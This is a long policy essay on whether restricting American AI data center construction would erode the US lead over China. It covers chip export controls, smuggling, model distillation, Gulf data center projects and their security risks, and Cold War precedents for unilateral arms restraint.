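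Money is a second constraint on China. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Carnegie expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, by Epoch's estimate. These figures leave out the Chinese government's spending on data centers. State money could make up for weak revenue, but China would still lack the chips that Huawei can't make and the US government won't license.

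Smuggling has eased the shortage considerably. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in China at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws.

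Washington has also allowed some chip sales to China. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Nvidia then paused production because Beijing had not approved the imports. This suggests that the Chinese government was willing to do without some American chips even when it could have them.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. An American rule in force since November 19 tries to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for three broad groups of countries, one of which includes China.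 It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which dealers might divert chips. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is an interim rule, which the government can revise, and how strict a license requirement is depends on the officials who decide on the applications. The rule is too new to have affected any model on the market.

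### How fast a slowdown would use up the lead

Suppose the lead is six months and American developers run at half their normal speed for a year. They make six months of progress while Chinese developers, at an unchanged pace, make twelve, so the lead is gone by the end of the year. At 90 percent speed, the Americans make 10.8 months of progress and lose 1.2 months of the lead. With speed written as a fraction of normal,

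months of lead lost = (1 − American speed) × months of slowdown.

A six-month lead would therefore last five years if American progress slowed to 90 percent speed, two years at 75 percent and six months if it stopped. If the lead is three months, each time is half as long.

Data center limits affect the speed of AI development indirectly, but we can compare the delay they cause with the lead. A pause in a large state might delay American labs by a week or two, which is a small part of even a three-month lead. A year-long national halt that delayed them by five to ten months would use up a three-month lead and probably most or all of a six-month one. If the labs are nine months ahead, they might still be in front when construction resumed. The uncertainty about the lead therefore matters a great deal for judging a national moratorium but little for judging state pauses.

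If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would shrink the lead more slowly than if they advanced independently. Suppose half of China's progress depends on America's. If American developers slowed to half speed, Chinese developers would slow to 75 percent. Over a year the Chinese would make nine months of progress and the Americans six, so the lead would shrink by three months instead of the six it would shrink if China's progress were independent.

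| American speed for one year | Months of lead lost if China's pace is unchanged | Months lost if half of China's progress depends on America's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 0% | 12 | 6 |

The last column is somewhat too favorable to a slowdown, because copiers would still have several months of American progress to catch up on when it began. A Chinese lab that only copied, always six months behind, would continue at full speed for the first six months of an American slowdown. It would then slow down too, and could never overtake the American labs. Reliance on copying therefore does little to protect the American lead at first, but much more later.

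### How much Chinese developers depend on American models

Parekh says three things helped Chinese companies stay close behind: using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of the best American ones. This kind of training, called distillation, is much cheaper than discovering how to produce answers of the same quality.

The steady gap also suggests that Chinese developers depend on American models. By Epoch's measurements, open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in the first part of 2026. Raschka put the gap at two to three months in November and December. If Chinese developers worked independently with a seventh of the compute, one would expect them to fall steadily further behind. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, was surprised that this hadn't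 happened, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Open models could have this weakness because they learned to imitate good answers without all the ability behind them, although training toward public tests would have the same effect.

There is also decent evidence that Moonshot did more than copy American models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor mainly because of much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards it for success. This takes a developer's own compute and doesn't require anyone else's answers. Maier warns that the announcement is a product launch rather than a technical report. But Willison reports that when the model came out, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Fable 5.1,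 GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that only copied would have trouble passing three of the leading American models within two months.

Amazon's results also suggest that Chinese developers have considerable skill of their own. Amazon has far more money and easier access to chips than Moonshot, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi.

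Chinese dependence on American models is probably substantial but far from total, and nobody has measured it well. The next few months should provide more evidence, because American labs acted against distillation in November, at about the same time as Washington restricted rented chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may widen to as much as nine months. If it does, the timing will make it hard to tell how much of the change came from losing American outputs and how much from losing American chips.

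American developers could also come to depend on Chinese models. Chinese companies publish the parameters of their best models, so if one of them overtook the best American models, American developers could download it the same day and learn from it. That would make a Chinese lead hard to keep. China could stop publishing, though, and would have more reason to do so once it was ahead.

### Chip controls and construction limits

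Some people who want to protect the American lead think it depends more on chip controls than on data center construction. Existing estimates allow a rough comparison. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and will get almost another million from Huawei in 2026, so the exports would roughly double the compute it would otherwise have by the end of the year.

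Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by about four to seven months. That is about as much as a year-long national halt would, and many times more than a pause in one state. Smuggling has already increased China's compute by about half, which would shorten the lead by two to four months at the same rate. Alexander's conversion may be too high, since a sevenfold advantage has produced a lead of only three to nine months. But a lower conversion would reduce the estimated effects of both chip sales and construction limits.

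The claim is therefore right about every construction limit short of a national moratorium. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) treats both smuggling abroad and permitting at home as threats to the American lead, but so far smuggling has probably done much more damage than refused permits.

Some evidence supports Nat Purser's worry that chip controls push China to build its own chip industry. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the memory maker CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier. The article credits tighter American controls with speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. CXMT is the company whose expansion Huawei most needs. However, CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth to new capacity and to high prices during a worldwide memory shortage,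 which would have helped the company with or without controls.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) offer more careful evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers forked, or made their own copies of, public code projects for language models around major American policy events. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

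The difference between the countries is large, but the increase is only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't claim that the controls caused all of it. They note that China's Five-Year Plans had made technological self-reliance a national priority before 2022, which is a reason for caution about attributing the increase to the controls.

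Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for training is less clear. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But Epoch reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

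Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes how export controls could backfire. Chinese labs that have to use Huawei's chips would find faults in its software, Huawei would fix them, and the better software would attract more labs. This process has only begun, and labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Epoch expects that preference to last at least a few years.

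The two sides of this dispute disagree partly because they have different time frames in mind. Epoch projects that Huawei will remain far behind through 2030, so any boost it gets from export controls in that period would be small compared with the chips they keep out of China. After 2030, a Chinese chip industry that developed without American suppliers might be worth more to China than the chips it missed. Someone who expects AI to reach critical levels of capability within a few years should therefore favor strict controls, while someone who expects a contest of several decades has more reason to worry that the controls will strengthen China's chip industry.

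That is a problem for supporters of a long American halt, because each year of delay gives China's chipmakers another year to improve before the most important models exist. A halt of several years would depend on chip controls still working when they are most likely to be losing their effect. Parrack lists the failure of export controls as one way his case for slower research could fail. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes its optimism depend instead on Washington getting serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

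## Where blocked data centers would be built instead

People who raise the race objection often warn that data centers refused in the United States will be built in authoritarian countries instead, usually in the Persian Gulf. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says American construction is starting to stall because of energy shortages and permitting rules. It adds that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want to host AI data centers, are not democracies.

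A developer whose project is blocked could build it in the Gulf instead, but there are usually easier places to build. The largest Gulf projects also began before American opposition became significant.

### How companies choose a site

Companies that build AI data centers mainly want a lot of electricity soon, even if it costs more. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi, will cost about $30 billion. If the owners need to earn that back over five years, each month the site sits idle costs them about $500 million. A gigawatt of electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $440 million a year, so half-price power would save about $220 million a year, and a one-month delay would cancel more than two years of those savings.

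Companies also need permission to bring in chips, courts that will enforce their contracts, and investors. The Gulf states have plenty of power and money. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, written when the big deals were announced in 2025, forecast more than 6 gigawatts of data centers operating in the region by 2030. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that Gulf regulators are more accommodating than American ones. But AI chips bound for the Gulf have needed US government approval, and a company in a dispute with a Gulf ruler can't expect much help from the local courts.

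A developer that loses a vote in one American county can look for another American site, where it needs no export license and already knows the law. Land is not scarce either. Masley estimates that all data center buildings in 2028 will together take up about as much space as Disney World. Moving abroad becomes the main alternative only if so many states refuse data centers that the others run short of power, or if Congress stops construction nationwide. Even then, a company could try Canada, Norway or Japan before an authoritarian country.

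### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Three places have already limited data centers, and their experience shows where some of the growth went. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and lifted the pause in January 2022. In the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than a gigawatt in 2024, including sites that developers had only planned or started. This is the best example of a pause pushing data centers into another country. Nat Purser uses Singapore's experience to predict what an American moratorium would do.

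Singapore's pause probably explains some of Johor's growth, but not all of it. Most of the growth came after the pause had ended, during the AI boom. Singapore was still rationing permits then, and its first round of approvals allowed only about 80 megawatts. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and Chinese companies wanted to rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

Ireland's grid operator stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin at about the time Singapore's pause ended. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, as companies filled sites that already had connections. Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality paused new data centers for a year in 2019 and then capped their growth. When the Dutch government paused permits for the largest sites nationwide in 2022, it exempted two areas in the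 north. Developers could still build in those areas or in other European democracies.

None of these cases involves data centers moving to a clearly authoritarian country, because Malaysia holds competitive elections. American officials worry about Johor because of chip smuggling, and the Commerce Secretary justified the November licensing rule by citing a "higher-than-normal risk" of smuggling, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

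Developers who moved a project to Malaysia could face problems there too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 percent of them. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in the Netherlands.

These cases are only weak evidence about AI training. Singapore's data centers mostly served customers nearby, and distance slows a service down, so developers wanted a site just across the water in Johor. A training run has no customers waiting for it, so it could go much farther away, to Abu Dhabi for example, but it could also go anywhere in the United States. If New York blocked data centers, developers would probably build in a neighboring state such as Pennsylvania. Only a national moratorium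 would leave American developers with nowhere to build at home. They would then need hundreds of megawatts at one site and a legal supply of advanced chips, and few of the companies that moved to Johor in 2021 needed either.

### The Gulf campuses in late 2026

The largest Gulf project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the Emirati company G42 will build it and American companies will help operate it. The two governments agreed to reserve its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. G42 is closely tied to the state because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls it, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

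Very little of the campus is running. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

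Iranian attacks have also changed the plan. In March, they damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, put some sites underground and add air defenses. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

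Saudi Arabia's main developer is Humain. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51 percent of it and the state oil company, Aramco, owns the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain aims to build 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and a state infrastructure fund is lending it $667 million. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that builders have started on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) gives a higher figure for Humain's plans, more than 6 gigawatts.

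Even with the higher Saudi figure, the two countries' plans total about 11 gigawatts, or roughly seven months of American growth at S&P Global's rate for 2026. The 200 megawatts due in Abu Dhabi this year are about 1 percent of what the United States is adding, and they will arrive more than a year and a half after the announcement. If Congress stopped American construction, the Gulf could take on only a small part of it in the first year or two.

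American opposition to data centers can't have been the main cause of these projects. Opponents had stopped only a handful of American projects by the end of 2024, and nobody had seriously proposed a national moratorium when Trump went to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Gulf governments wanted an industry to replace oil, and they had energy and money to offer. Slow grid connections in the United States probably contributed, and CSIS says that slow connections and permitting rules push companies to look abroad. But grid delays aren't evidence of opposition, since a company can wait years for a connection even in a town that wants its data center.

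There is clearly some American demand for Gulf compute. Humain's latest deal with Nvidia adds 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The UAE, in return for chips, promised to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, the venture also behind the first phase of the UAE's own project. Under a national moratorium, that money would have no American sites to fund, and the UAE might spend some of it on building faster at home.

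### The conditions Washington has set

The Gulf campuses can grow only as fast as the United States approves chip exports to them. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips if they met security and reporting requirements, which the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* doesn't specify. That was enough to fill about 100 megawatts of data center capacity in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

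The US loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI, bring these chips into the country without a license. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do the same until April 6, 2027. After that, they need new approval unless they have "become U.S. companies". The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define this phrase, and expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

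The rule also gives Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, license-free access to advanced chips. People who oppose limits on American data centers because the limits might give an authoritarian government control of such chips have much more reason to worry about this rule than about a zoning vote in Ohio.

### What a host government could do

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that a foreign site's location, ownership and workloads create security risks that companies don't weigh when choosing the site. The host government controls the police, the grid and the roads around the data center, even if an American company runs everything inside.

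A host government's mildest option would be a legal demand. It could order the operator to hand over customers' data, reveal who is using the chips, or give a government agency priority. An American company could refuse, but its local employees would then face local judges. Encryption helps if the company keeps the keys in another country. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also proposed "digital embassies", data centers where a foreign government's data would remain under that government's own law, though the host could later revoke this protection.

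A more serious step would be to copy a model's weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that this size makes weights easier to defend than ideas, which a spy can memorize. Copying the weights would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but more than 18 days if the operator capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second.

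A site used only for training could accept a strict cap on outgoing data, because it sends out little. One that answered a billion questions a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text, which would make a stolen copy of the weights easier to hide. A government whose guards control the gate could bypass the network and have someone carry the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. To protect against that, the company would have to encrypt the weights so that only its own chips could read them, or keep its newest models at home. Theft of weights is probably the worst of these risks, because nobody can undo it.

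The host could also cut the power. Backup generators would help for only a few days, and on-site gas turbines need fuel that the host probably supplies. A better safeguard is spare capacity in other countries, along with copies of the models and data, so that the company would lose only computing time in a shutdown. So far the danger has come from the hosts' enemies. Amazon's services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September, six months after the Iranian strikes, and Stargate UAE is near an air base that houses American troops.

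If relations broke down completely, the UAE government could seize the chips. Stargate UAE will have room for about 700,000 of them at 1.4 kilowatts each. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, they could train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in about five days. But the government would get no new software, spare parts or replacements from Nvidia. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the seized chips' share of it would fall by 60 percent in the first year and by 94 percent within three. The threat of losing future chips should therefore deter a government that expects a long contest, but it would do less to deter one that thinks the next year will be decisive. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their maker regularly renews permission, which would deter seizure in either case.

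A host would most likely use all these powers as bargaining leverage. It may never need to exercise them, because an American company with billions of dollars at stake will lobby Washington on the host's behalf. The host may also be an investor. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. The best protection is to keep any one host's share of compute small. Washington also has leverage, and has used it to get the UAE to promise to cut its AI ties with China. G42 also has to satisfy American officials again by April.

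Regular inspections would make several of these safeguards more credible. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, describes a Commerce Department program that gives approved foreign data centers easier access to chips if they meet security standards. The program may also require on-site reviews and commitments from the host government. Transformer adds that its value depends on which conditions Washington sets and how well it enforces them. Washington has given the UAE's armed forces license-free access, which makes strict enforcement there seem less likely.

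### Who runs and supplies data centers abroad

American companies run much of the world's computing outside the United States, which gives the US government some authority over it. Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries and recorded who ran each site or sold the cloud services on it. They used the money invested as a rough measure of compute.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
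|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (not Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies had some role, such as operator, owner or hardware supplier, in projects that made up 93 percent of AI investment, while Chinese companies had a role in 0.3 percent. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

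Richardson and colleagues combine their results with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's compute is on American soil. If American companies operate 56 percent of AI data centers elsewhere, Washington has a legal claim over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.56), or about 80 percent of the total. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips put 72 percent of computing power in the United States and 10 percent in China. Adding 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent would bring the American share to about 82 percent.

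An American company that moved a project from Virginia to Johor would still have to obey American law. Washington could order it to cut off a customer, keep records or report large training runs. But as Richardson and colleagues stress, a legal claim is not the same as control. The host country also has a legal claim, and its soldiers would be the ones outside the building in a crisis.

The numbers are also rough. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify the operator for more than a third of the investment, and they think public sources miss many Chinese projects. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals. Those deals fit the pattern of American chips and American operators, but they give a company close to the ruling family a much larger role.

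### Whether Washington could refuse the chips

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the United States could stop blocked projects from moving abroad by refusing to export chips. A data center in Abu Dhabi, for example, is useless without chips, and the chips are American designs.

Washington could probably prevent companies from relocating data centers abroad, but its current rules allow it. The November rule's license requirement for countries such as Malaysia exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and its limit on serving Chinese customers starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips. Neither provision would stop Microsoft from moving a project from Virginia to Johor for its own use, and the July rule would let it take the chips to Abu Dhabi. Washington would have to restrict American companies, but a July 2025 executive order directs officials to promote American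 AI exports.

The harm to allies would depend on how many countries a ban covered. If it covered only authoritarian hosts, Britain and Japan would lose nothing and might gain some of the projects. The Gulf states would lose the most, and they might turn to China. War on the Rocks describes a small shift of this kind. When extra American reviews slowed purchases of cloud services, some Saudi and Emirati buyers began to favor Huawei, which had a data center region ready to use in Riyadh, although no wave of switching was documented. The Gulf states also prefer not to commit to a single partner. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE has accepted American conditions on G42 while investing in the French developer Mistral and trying out models derived from Alibaba's.

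However, Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips for a Gulf campus. A one-gigawatt campus using the same chips as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would need about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Sending chips to Riyadh would also leave fewer for Chinese developers, who are already short of them.

The better argument against such a ban is that Gulf data centers may help the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the country with the most compute will lead, and that Washington should therefore add to its total through partners overseas. This makes sense for someone who mainly fears falling behind China, provided the campuses stay under effective American control, but it also gives that person less reason to worry about relocation. Someone who mainly fears what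 authoritarian governments would do with advanced AI should prefer the ban, even if it leaves the United States with somewhat less compute.

A ban that covered nearly every country, like the one in the Moratorium Act, would harm allies far more. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, almost all of it built on American designs, and they have no other large supplier. Even the milder November rule has caused friction, and Singapore is reviewing how it affects the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). If Washington stopped construction at home and also cut off its allies, China would be the only large country still adding AI chips in quantity. A ban limited to authoritarian hosts would avoid most of that damage, and Washington could adopt it without restricting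 any American data centers.

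## What followed when states restrained their weapons programs first

Pause advocates hope that if the United States limits itself first, China will respond in kind. People made similar arguments during the Cold War. In October 1961, six weeks after Soviet tests ended a long halt to nuclear testing, the psychologist Charles Osgood told a student disarmament group at Harvard that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope. He argued that because the great powers habitually responded to each other's moves, they might also reciprocate restraint (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes Mulford Sibley making the related point that both sides had armed through unilateral steps, without a treaty requiring it.

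### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Osgood set out his method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One country announces a small conciliatory step, invites its rival to take a similar one, and carries out its own without waiting for a promise. If the rival responds, the steps get larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. If it doesn't, the first country can try a few more small steps of different kinds, and reverse them if the rival exploits them.

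The method requires that the rival be able to see that the first country has done what it announced. The risk in each step has to match how well the rival has responded so far. The first country must always remain able to defend itself, which for Osgood meant keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. These rules exclude a large opening concession.

### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It gave up very little, since it had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. McDonnell (2023) reports in *Working with the Adversary* that the timing angered President Eisenhower. He went ahead with the American series and had officials add tests in case a halt followed.

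But the Soviet announcement also put Eisenhower under pressure abroad. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that continued testing would cost the United States major allies, according to declassified documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). A panel of scientists advised that a ban would preserve the American lead in weapon design. On August 22, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did. All three hurried to test more weapons before the pause began. The Soviet Union set off 17 in September and October. It set off two more in early November, after the agreed start, but Eisenhower overlooked them.

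The halt then held for 34 months, although Eisenhower approved a few explosions with nuclear yields below a pound of TNT. The governments meant to negotiate a permanent ban during the halt, but they couldn't agree on how to check compliance. Experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In January 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that new data had raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons, so the United States wanted many more safeguards. Burr and Montford explain that the new data were misleading because the Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

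Suspicion did more damage to the testing moratorium than any known cheating. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union probably hadn't tested in secret, because getting caught would do it too much harm. A month later, a White House aide wrote that the real military case for resuming American tests was the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret. In June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insisted on no more than three inspections a year, when American officials usually had 20 in mind. He also renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin. President Kennedy began looking for a way out that would leave Moscow with the blame.

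The Soviet Union, under Khrushchev, resumed testing first. It announced the decision on August 30, 1961, and exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have prepared during the moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Together with Britain, they had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years before the moratorium.

Pause advocates can take some encouragement from the 34 months of mutual restraint, which held without a treaty or inspectors and lasted several times as long as the current American lead in AI. But the burst of testing that followed suggests that an informal halt gives states time to negotiate a treaty and can't replace one.

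### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. On August 5, the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Burr and Montford credit the speech and secret messages among the leaders with breaking the deadlock in negotiations.

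The halt probably had less influence than the dates alone would lead one to think. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so Khrushchev had presumably agreed to them before he heard about the halt. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that Khrushchev had also written to Kennedy in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, that it was time to end nuclear tests for good. He had other reasons to sign as well, since he wanted to isolate China, which was building its own bomb, and feared that West Germany would get one.

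Still, the United States had proposed much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. The missile crisis and the quarrel with China probably explain most of the change, but it is possible that the halt persuaded him when the offers alone had not.

The United States gave up little with Kennedy's promise, because it could keep testing underground. The promise was also easy to check, because instruments outside a country can detect an atmospheric explosion. The treaty therefore avoided the dispute over inspectors that had ruined the earlier talks.

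The same features limited what the treaty achieved. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. China and France never signed. China exploded its first bomb the year after the treaty and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

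President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969, that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defense. Reporters watched as the country destroyed its stocks. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban the weapons worldwide, but Moscow opposed it until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union signed the resulting convention in April 1972.

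Nixon's step was a complete success in winning signatures, but sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders secretly decided to build a huge new biological weapons program based on genetic engineering. About fifty research and production centers came to work on it, some part-time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. They developed microbes that antibiotics could not kill.

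The convention did not provide for routine inspections, so other governments learned very little. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made them suspicious, but no scientist defected from the program until 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision mostly from interviews, because the Soviet documents are still secret. Zilinskas gives much of the credit to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for modern biology and warned that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the party's leaders wouldn't pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons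 program, also had an interest in expanding it.

Many Soviet officials apparently didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued. The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States" in their book, which the Federation of American Scientists summarizes in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

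Nixon's restraint did not prevent the Soviet buildup, though it may not have caused it either, since nobody knows whether the Soviets decided on it before or after his announcement. The Soviet visitors could see that the United States had emptied one set of laboratories, but the tour couldn't prove there were no others.

### The matching cuts of Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted alone but challenged Moscow to do the same. Bush had telephoned the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, beforehand and told him that for some categories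 he would "spell out how the Soviet Union could take similar steps", according to the White House record of the call.

Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts to short-range weapons and took some further steps. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*, from the papers of one of his aides, includes a list Gorbachev handed Bush on October 29. He was taking 503 long-range missiles and all heavy bombers off alert, and would keep 5,000 long-range warheads instead of the 6,000 a new treaty allowed. American analysts noticed that he had counted some missiles that were already out of service, according to a declassified memo in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. Even so, the cuts were real, and Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

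The two presidents' pledges did not include inspections. Each side could watch the other's long-range missiles and bombers by satellite, but short-range warheads are small and easy to hide, so each side had to take much of the other's withdrawal of those warheads on trust.

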